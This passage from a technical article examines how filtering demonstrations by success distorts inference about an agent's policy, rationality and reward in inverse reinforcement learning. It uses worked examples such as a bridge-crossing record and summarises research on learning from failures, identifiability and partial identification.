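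Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people, a mixture of the two kinds of behaviour, did not help either. Milli and Dragan show with a small numerical example that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. Restated in terms of drivers, the example has three trips to the harbour, two by the coast road and one by the ring road, and six to the station, two by the ring road and four by the hill road. A model that gives the ring road a probability of 1/3 for both groups matches these frequencies exactly, but under it a trip on the ring road gives no evidence about the destination. A second model raises the ring road's probability to 2/3 for station drivers. It makes the nine trips a quarter as probable as the first model does, but gives the true destinations of the three ring-road trips a joint probability of 4/27, compared with 1/8 under the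 first.

The less accurate model does better here only because the learner assumes the two destinations are equally common, when twice as many trips go to the station. With the right proportions, the accurate model would be better at both jobs. Filtering can easily cause this kind of error, because it changes each group's share of the record.

### Why success filters make agents look more rational

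Teaching can make a demonstrator look less rational, because a model that doesn't account for teaching treats instructive detours as mistakes. When Ho and colleagues fitted an ordinary softmax model to the coloured-tile routes, the noise level 1/β was 0.02 for seven of the eight reward functions in the group only doing the task. In the teaching group, it was higher for four of the eight and reached 0.30 for one.

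A success filter has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent has one choice left, between an action a that succeeds with probability k_a and a worse action b that succeeds with probability k_b. If success is worth 1 unit and failure nothing, each action's value equals its keep rate. By the formula derived earlier, the observed log-odds are then β(k_a − k_b) + log(k_a/k_b), and a learner that knows these values but ignores the filter estimates

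β̂ = β + log(k_a/k_b) / (k_a − k_b).

The added term is always greater than 1, because no success rate exceeds 1. It is especially large for difficult tasks. For an agent whose true β is 1:

| Success rates of the two actions | Better action, all runs | Better action, successful runs | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 57% | 67% | 2.4 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 52% | 69% | 7.9 |

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found that overestimating the rationality level β harms reward inference more than underestimating it. They simulated people navigating grids whose coloured cells carried different rewards, and gave each learner 1,000 candidate reward functions. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or decisions about when to stop a robot. One learner always set β to 1. Another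 first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four known rewards. Each then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces. When the simulated people were very noisy, the learner that estimated β lost much less reward than the one that assumed β was 1, and did about as well as a learner that knew the true β.

In their explanation, if a person always makes the best choice, the true reward fits the data at least as well as any other, whatever value β̂ the learner assumes for β. But if the person makes a mistake that loses them d units of reward, the probability of their choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β̂d). For a mistake that loses 1 unit, this limit is 0.37 if β̂ is 1, and 0.0004 if β̂ is 7.9, the value from the table. A learner that assumes too high a β therefore infers some other reward that would make the mistake sensible, and becomes confident in it.

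Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Estimating β improved inference from the demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is small, but the pattern matches the simulations. But estimating β gave no improvement for simulated people who were too optimistic about what would happen.

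They did not study filtered data, but their result suggests when an inflated β will do harm. In the two-goal example, suppose a learner estimates how reliable agents are from the record that includes one in ten of the failures. It concludes that agents with goal X end at X 94% of the time and agents with goal Y end at X only 9% of the time. It then watches a new agent with no filter and sees it end at X. The learner gives goal X a probability of 0.91, when the correct probability is 0.545. It will make this error for half of the agents whose goal is Y.

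If the new runs have passed through the same filter, the inflated estimate is the right one to use, because it describes how agents appear in that record. It can mislead when it is carried over from edited recordings to unedited behaviour, or from an easy task to a hard one. Ghosal and colleagues advise choosing a low β when no good estimate is available, which seems particularly sound for a learner that has seen only successes.

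### Keeping the failures and labelling them

A log that keeps the rejected runs and marks them as failures avoids this inflation, because it shows how often the agent goes wrong. The labels can also reveal the goal. In the two-goal example, if "failed" means that the agent missed its own goal, a failed run that ends at Y identifies the goal as X just as surely as a successful run that ends at X.

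*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) presented a method that learns from both successful and failed demonstrations, whereas earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods had treated failures as noise and removed them. The method builds on the maximum causal entropy model and learns two sets of reward weights, which it adds together. It adjusts the first set until the learner's average features match those of the successes. The second set penalises features that are more common in the failures than in the learner's own behaviour, and rewards those that are less common. Features that are equally common in both get a weight near zero in this second set, so the learner can still copy what the failed runs did right.

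Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. The robot learned the task better with this method than with the same model trained on successes alone, even when the failed runs also reached the target. When the successes showed only how to reach the target and the failures showed only collisions, it also collided less. They obtained similar results with rewards learned from 47 expert runs of a real robot moving among people and 59 failures.

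However, none of these failures came from an attempt at the task. For safety, someone produced the 59 failures in a simulator by deliberately running into people, following them or standing too close. In the simulated tests, the failures came from an agent with a different reward, such as one for hitting the obstacle. Most runs that a reviewer rejects come from an agent that was trying to succeed, so they are evidence of the agent's goal and its noise as well as examples of what to avoid.

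In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li and Zhang instead turn failures into inequalities that help narrow down the reward. In *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026) studied which failures are worth including. They collected 50 successful and 50 failed attempts to lift a cube with a remotely controlled robot arm in simulation, then compared a standard imitation model with one that gives each demonstration its own small set of adjustable numbers. These numbers change which parts of the input the model attends to, and training pushes the patterns for successes and failures apart. When the robot runs, it uses the numbers from the successful demonstration whose opening image looks most like the current scene.

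This also gives a measure of how close a failure is to the successes, namely how little the model's attention changes when a success's numbers replace the failure's own. Miyamoto and colleagues used the measure to select ten failures at a time and retrained both models:

| Training data | Success rate, standard model | Success rate, modified model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successes | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| 50 successes and all 50 failures | 71.6% | 77.8% |
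| 50 successes and 10 random failures | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| 50 successes and the 10 closest failures | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| 50 successes and 10 middling failures | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| 50 successes and the 10 most distant failures | 70.4% | 71.8% |

For the modified model, ten well-chosen failures were at least as useful as all 50. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that near misses show which small differences decide the outcome, while distant failures mostly reflect different circumstances. The results for the closest failures and those at a middling distance are too similar to rank, because success rates varied by several percentage points between training runs. The poor result for the most distant failures is clearer, though it comes from a single simulated task.

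## What can be inferred when the filter is unknown

A log that labels failures also shows how often each action leads to failure. Without one, the learner may not know the keep rates. For example, the estimate that 80% of travellers chose the bridge relied on knowing that the bridge was open a quarter of the time.

Suppose nobody knows how often the bridge was open, and let k be its keep rate. Everyone who takes the road arrives, and the clerk's book has equal numbers of arrivals by each route. The bridge's share of travellers times k must therefore equal the road's share, so the bridge's share is 1/(1 + k). That is 0.5 if the bridge was always open (k = 1), 0.8 if k is 0.25, and 0.9 if k is 1/9. All three pairs of k and bridge share give the book the same probability, so more entries would not help to choose between them.

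### Why the record alone cannot settle the policy

The same problem arises with any number of actions. Suppose that in some state the actions appear in the record with frequencies f(a), and somebody proposes a policy π(a) that gives each of these actions some probability. Let the keep rates be

k(a) = c × f(a)/π(a),

with c small enough that no keep rate exceeds 1. The reweighting formula divides π(a) × k(a), which is c × f(a), by the sum of these products over all actions. That sum is c, because the frequencies add up to 1. The filtered policy is therefore f(a), exactly as in the record. Since the proposed policy was arbitrary, every policy over the same actions fits the record under some filter.

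For instance, the book is consistent with 80% of travellers having taken the road, if every bridge traveller arrived and only a quarter of the road travellers did. Policies that include actions missing from the record are also consistent with it, if the filter's keep rate for those actions is zero. The same argument applies to whole trajectories, even if the learner knows the environment's transition probabilities, as long as the filter may depend on anything in the trajectory.

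If a proposed policy gives an action far less probability than its share of the records, the filter must have removed most journeys. This is because the overall keep rate c can't exceed the smallest value of π(a)/f(a). For example, if only one traveller in a thousand took the road, yet half the entries are by road, the filter must have removed at least 99.8% of all journeys. A learner that knows the filter kept at least 40% of journeys can conclude that the bridge's share was between 0.2 and 0.8.

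### Facts that remove the ambiguity

If 250 travellers departed and the book lists 100 arrivals, the range for the bridge's share is the same, 0.2 to 0.8, because the missing 150 could have taken either route. But if everyone who takes the road arrives, the missing 150 must all have taken the bridge, so the count determines both the bridge's share, 200/250, and its keep rate, 50/200.

Social scientists use similar facts when they don't know why people take part in a study. In *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019) calculate a range of estimates under minimal assumptions about who takes part. They narrow the range with information about the whole population, such as the survey's response rate or the average of a characteristic. They used the method to estimate the effect of education on income in UK Biobank, a large health study whose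 volunteers are far from a random sample, and found that relatively few such facts could give informative ranges.

A second record with a different filter helps only if the learner knows something about how the filters differ. Suppose the town repairs the bridge, travellers keep the same policy, and the new pages of the book list three arrivals by the bridge for every one by the road. The recorded odds, which equal the underlying odds times the bridge's keep rate, have risen from 1 to 3. If the learner knows only that the repair tripled the time the bridge is open, the new pages add no information about the travellers' policy, because the recorded odds would have tripled whatever the travellers preferred. If it knows instead that the repair added 50 percentage points, the underlying odds times 0.5 must equal the increase of 2, so the underlying odds are 4 and the share who take the bridge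 is again 0.8.

Two filters on the same runs can be more useful than one. Suppose a camera near the bridge photographed 40 of the travellers heading for it, and 10 of those 40 appear in the clerk's book. We can then estimate that about a quarter of bridge travellers arrive, even without knowing what fraction the camera photographed. This works only if the camera was equally likely to photograph travellers who got across and those who didn't.

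Someone could also watch a few travellers set out. If 16 of 20 head for the bridge, its estimated share is 0.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The hundred entries in the book do not narrow this interval, because they depend on an unknown keep rate. But the learner can combine the two samples to estimate that keep rate, then use it to correct other pages of the book if the bridge was closed equally often when those pages were written.

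Unfiltered runs can also help to identify the rule behind a strict filter, which the kept runs alone cannot do because a rule that keeps everything fits them perfectly. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, proved that a learner with kept samples and samples from a reference distribution can recover any rule from a class of limited complexity. In the simplest case, the number of samples needed for an error rate of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε². The reference distribution need not match the agent's behaviour, as long as nothing the agent does often is very rare in it, so a log in which half the runs came from other drivers would be enough.

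### Comparing recorded transitions with known ones

Chance in the environment can reveal a filter, as in the example of the icy road where no recorded car skidded. If a learner knows that the bridge is open only a quarter of the time, the lack of failed crossings in the clerk's book is just as suspicious.

The same comparison can sometimes recover the policy, because a transition's recorded frequency divided by its true probability is k(s′)/k(s, a). Suppose two actions, a and b, can both lead to the state s′, and the filter treats all runs that reach s′ alike. The value of k(s′) is then the same for both actions, so dividing one ratio by the other gives

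[T⁺(s′|s, a)/T(s′|s, a)] / [T⁺(s′|s, b)/T(s′|s, b)] = k(s, b)/k(s, a).

Both the bridge and the road lead to the town. The ratio is 1/0.25 = 4 for the bridge and 1 for the road, so the road's keep rate is four times the bridge's. Without knowing the clerk's rule, the learner multiplies the recorded odds of 1 by 4 and gets a share of 0.8 for the bridge. But if the clerk had also omitted half of those who arrived by the bridge, the recorded transitions would look the same and the true share would be 0.89.

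A deterministic environment gives no such signal, because the recorded transitions are the true ones under any filter. A developer who receives a folder of correct answers from a language model cannot tell from the transitions whether anybody removed the wrong ones. Even in a random environment, the transitions don't reveal some filters. If an editor discards half of all bridge trips at random, regardless of outcome, the success rate stays at 25%, but the recorded odds of choosing the bridge fall by half.

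### Detecting selection from the pattern of choices

Dependence between events can sometimes reveal a filter when the transitions do not. In an earlier example, a driver passes a junction twice and an editor deletes every trip with two detours, so the surviving trips look as if the driver allows only one detour per trip.

Suppose the record also shows the traffic before the second pass, which is heavy half the time. A driver without such a limit takes the second detour with probability 0.8 in heavy traffic and 0.2 in light traffic. A driver with the limit does the same unless the trip already includes a detour. Among the trips with no second detour, the share that include a first detour is:

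| Explanation | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The editor deletes trips with two detours | 50% | 50% |
| The driver allows one detour per trip | 83% | 56% |

The first detour and the traffic are related in the second row because a driver who sits through heavy traffic has often already used the one permitted detour. They are unrelated in the first row because the editor deletes none of these trips.

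In *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2024) proved that, with enough data, tests of this kind can distinguish selection from direct influence without assuming a particular form for the probabilities. They assumed that no two variables are independent by coincidence and that certain patterns of influence are absent. With further restrictions, the result also covers hidden common causes. They tested the method on artificial data and on music, where a composer selects combinations of notes to suit a theme.

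These assumptions exclude the filters that could make the test fail. By the argument above, an editor who also considered the traffic could delete trips by the unlimited driver until the record matched the second row exactly. Zheng and colleagues rule out such an editor by assuming that selection does not link neighbouring events, here the first detour and the traffic. Their method also identifies only which events the selection depends on, and the learner still needs the keep rates to recover the policy.

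*Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* (Qiu, Zheng and Zhang, 2024) applies the idea to demonstrations without assuming that anyone deleted data. It treats a subgoal as a selection on the agent's own actions. For example, someone whose subgoal is a picnic goes shopping and then drives to the park, so the demonstration contains the actions that lead to a picnic.

Three possible explanations for a link between states and actions are a hidden common cause, an intermediate step and selection by a subgoal. When the subgoal is held fixed, the link should disappear under the first two explanations but remain under selection. In 100 driving trajectories covering two routes, the link remained, with a p-value of 0.00 to two decimal places.

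They then developed a method that looks for recurring patterns of states and actions and treats each as a subtask. It divided the driving trajectories where the two routes cross. In a simulated kitchen, an agent that used subtasks learned from two tasks earned higher returns on new combinations of those subtasks than three earlier methods did. It also did so on a task with five subtasks, although each training task had four.

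These results support the method as a way to find useful subtasks, but they are weak evidence of selection. All three explanations leave out the possibility that the state directly influences the action. A driver who looks at the road and reacts would produce the same link without selection. The main method also assumes that hidden common causes and selection do not occur together, which Qiu and colleagues describe as its main limitation.

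The method also would not detect a filter like the clerk's. Qiu and colleagues require that the subgoal provide no information about the next state once the current state and action are known. Inclusion in the clerk's book provides a great deal of information about the next state, because it shows that the bridge was open.

### Unknown filters of a simple form

A learner can do much better if it knows the form of the distribution before filtering and knows that the filter is strict. Suppose measurements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean m. The density at 1 divided by the density at 0 is exp(m − 0.5). If the filter kept all values near 0 and near 1, and the two groups are equally common in the record, m must be 0.5, whatever else the filter removed. If the filter kept all values near 0 but only half of those near 1, the estimate would be too low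 by log 2, or 0.69.

Using all the data also requires an estimate of which values the filter keeps. In 2024, Lee and colleagues gave a method for normal distributions and other exponential families that meet conditions such as having a log-concave density. The method requires the filter to keep at least a fixed share of the distribution, such as 1%, and the set of kept values to have a fairly simple boundary.

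For a normal distribution in d dimensions, the method needs about d^ℓ samples, where ℓ grows with the complexity of the boundary and the accuracy required. In ten dimensions, it needs about a million samples if ℓ is 6 and a trillion if ℓ is 12. A learner needs far fewer samples, a number polynomial in d and 1/ε for an error of ε, if it knows that the filter keeps everything on one side of a flat boundary or inside a box aligned with the axes. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that even a slightly more complicated set, the region outside several boxes, can require computing time exponential in 1/ε.

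Their method was also the first for linear regression with an unknown filter, but it required normally distributed input variables. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) replaced this requirement with a limit on how often extreme inputs occur. Its method applies when the filter keeps a case if its outcome falls in one of at most k intervals. A star survey may have several such intervals, because successive instruments and catalogues each remove stars in different ranges of brightness.

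The number of samples and the computing time are both polynomial in k, 1/ε and the number of input variables, d. The learner must know k and a lower limit on the share of cases kept, and the surviving inputs must vary enough to identify every coefficient. The noise is normal with a known variance. Kouridakis and colleagues note that the problem is impossible with no assumptions about the kept set.

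These theorems concern exponential families and linear regression, not policies. The maximum entropy model in a deterministic environment comes closest to fitting them, but, as with known filters, conditions designed for continuous densities do not carry over directly to discrete trajectories. A reviewer who misses some bad runs also violates the assumption that the filter is strict.

### Ambiguity that remains in complete data

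Even a complete record does not determine an agent's reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable with unlimited data. For a step-wise softmax or maximum causal entropy agent with a known β, two kinds of change to the reward leave the policy the same.

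One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. For example, suppose there is no discounting and a driver receives 2 extra units of reward for entering the town centre and loses 2 for leaving it. The total for any trip through the centre stays the same, so the driver has no reason to change route.

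The other change redistributes reward among an action's possible results without changing the average. Suppose travellers earn 1 unit for trying the bridge, whether or not it is open, perhaps because they like the view. Or suppose they earn 4 units for crossing and nothing if the bridge is closed. If the bridge is open a quarter of the time, both rewards average 1. If the road is worth −0.39 and β is 1, 80% of travellers choose the bridge under either reward.

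This ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose the town repairs the bridge, and it is then open three quarters of the time. Travellers who like the view still choose it 80% of the time. For those who want to cross, the bridge's average reward rises to 3, and 97% choose it. Records from before the repair could not have shown which would happen. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that where transition probabilities change, the old data place no limit on an action's new average reward, at least if rewards may depend on the next state.

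As long as the environment stays the same, neither change affects the difference in value between two actions, so all the indistinguishable rewards rank policies in the same order. An unknown filter is more damaging because it adds log [k(s, a)/k(s, b)]/β to that difference. We cannot even tell from the clerk's book whether travellers prefer the bridge or the road. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to narrow down the reward, but this would not remove the effect of an unknown filter that all the data passed through.

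### How far a small error can distort the reward

A learner that overlooks a filter has the wrong model of how the recorded actions arose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much errors in that model affect the inferred reward. Their worst-case result is for continuous actions. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is an agent that behaves almost exactly like the model in every state, yet the squared error in its inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

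One illustration uses a single recorded action. For a narrow range of rewards, the agent is a billion times more likely to act within a tiny interval around the recorded action than the model predicts. The interval is so small that the agent's overall behaviour hardly changes, but the recorded action becomes far more probable under those rewards. A filter could produce this effect only by discarding all but about one in a billion runs outside the interval, which a modest lower limit on the overall keep rate would rule out.

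Hong and colleagues also give a condition that limits the error in the inferred reward parameters. The logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the parameters vary, with curvature at least c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's real policy and the assumed one, averaged over the states the agent visits. The condition can hold only if an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises never becomes more likely again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues think this is true of many policies, but they give a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

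The bound becomes less useful as the filter gets stronger. Suppose the parameter is the log-odds of one option over another, and the learner knows it lies between −2 and 2. If the agent is indifferent and the filter keeps the two options at rates of 0.495 and 0.505, ignoring the filter causes an error of 0.02, and the bound allows about 0.03. For the clerk's book, the error is 1.39 and the bound allows about 3.8. No value between −2 and 2 is that far from the truth, so the bound excludes nothing.

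Hong and colleagues simulated agents that underestimated randomness, cared too little about the future or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing a game of landing a spacecraft, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. In every case, the reward error fell as the model improved.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because doubling a reward changes that distance without changing how policies are ranked, and two rewards with very close parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. They instead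 use a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically.

The choice of measure matters, for example, when an agent is almost indifferent between A and B. Suppose its log-odds of choosing A over B are 0.01, so it picks A 50.25% of the time, and a filter shifts the log-odds by −0.02. The learner then infers a slight preference for B. The parameter error is tiny, but the inferred ranking is the reverse of the true one, so the error on Skalse and Abate's measure is 1. If β is 1, the agent loses only 0.01 units of reward each time somebody acts on the wrong preference. Somebody who wants to serve the agent reasonably well can therefore tolerate the mistake, though it is serious for somebody who wants to know what the agent prefers.

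In this example, the learner could not detect the filtering from a poor fit, because the filtered record looks exactly like the complete record of a softmax agent that slightly prefers B.

### Reporting a range instead of one estimate

Without facts that identify the filter, a learner can report all the policies that fit some plausible filter:

1. Choose a range of plausible keep rates, using whatever is known about how somebody made the record.
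2. Fit the policy with the corrected likelihood for many filters across that range.
3. Report the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest.

Suppose local people agree that the bridge is open between 20% and 50% of the time. Its share of travellers is then between 0.67 and 0.83. Sampling error from a hundred entries widens the range to between 0.57 and 0.88. More entries would narrow it towards 0.67 to 0.83, but no further.

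The range may be wide for one conclusion and narrow for another. In the earlier example of a reviewer who lets some reckless runs through, the record contained 450 careful and 10 reckless runs that began with A, and 150 careful and 70 reckless runs that began with B. If the learner does not know what share of reckless runs the reviewer let through, the estimates are:

| Share of reckless runs let through | Agent picks A | Reckless after A | Reckless after B |
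|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68% | 2% | 32% |
| 50% | 62% | 4% | 48% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| 10% | 39% | 18% | 82% |

We cannot tell from the record whether the agent prefers A or B. But in every row the agent is more reckless after B than after A, and this conclusion holds for any reviewer who treats reckless runs the same whether they began with A or B.

A learner can also report how strong a filter would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If 75% of the runs in a record show A and the rest show B, the agent prefers A unless the filter kept runs with A at least three times as often as runs with B. Readers can then judge whether such a filter is likely.

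Another approach assumes a limit on how much the missing cases differ from the recorded ones. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) illustrates this with six values between 0 and 1, of which a researcher sees only 0.1, 0 and 0.2. With no assumption about the other three, the overall average could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55. The researcher can narrow this range by assuming that the average of the unseen values is within some distance K of the observed average, 0.1. But the true overall average is 0.417, so the narrowed range excludes it if K is below about 0.63.

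The choice of K matters just as much in the travellers example. If 250 travellers set out, and the proportion who took the bridge among the 150 missing from the book was within 0.2 of the proportion among those recorded in it, then between 0.38 and 0.62 of all the travellers took the bridge. The true proportion is 0.8, which is outside that range, because every missing traveller took the bridge. A small K is a poor assumption when the filter removes one kind of behaviour.

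Assumptions about the shape of the distribution can also narrow a range. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) considers samples drawn with unknown probabilities and argues that an existing method often gives needlessly wide ranges for the mean. Assuming a normal distribution makes them much narrower. Assuming only that the logarithm of the density is concave narrows them less, but still noticeably.

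For rewards, the result can be a set instead of a range. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. They keep every reward consistent with all these limits, so adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. Their guarantees require the limits to be correct. If somebody has deleted a demonstrator's failures, the stated limit may be too strict, and the set may exclude the true reward.

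A learner can also assign probabilities to the possible filters and average over them, but the record may not be able to correct a bad guess. Suppose one learner is almost certain that the bridge is open a quarter of the time, and another is almost certain that it is open half the time. Because the book's entries are split evenly, the first learner will conclude that about 80% of travellers chose the bridge, and the second about 67%. More entries with the same split will not bring their estimates closer together.
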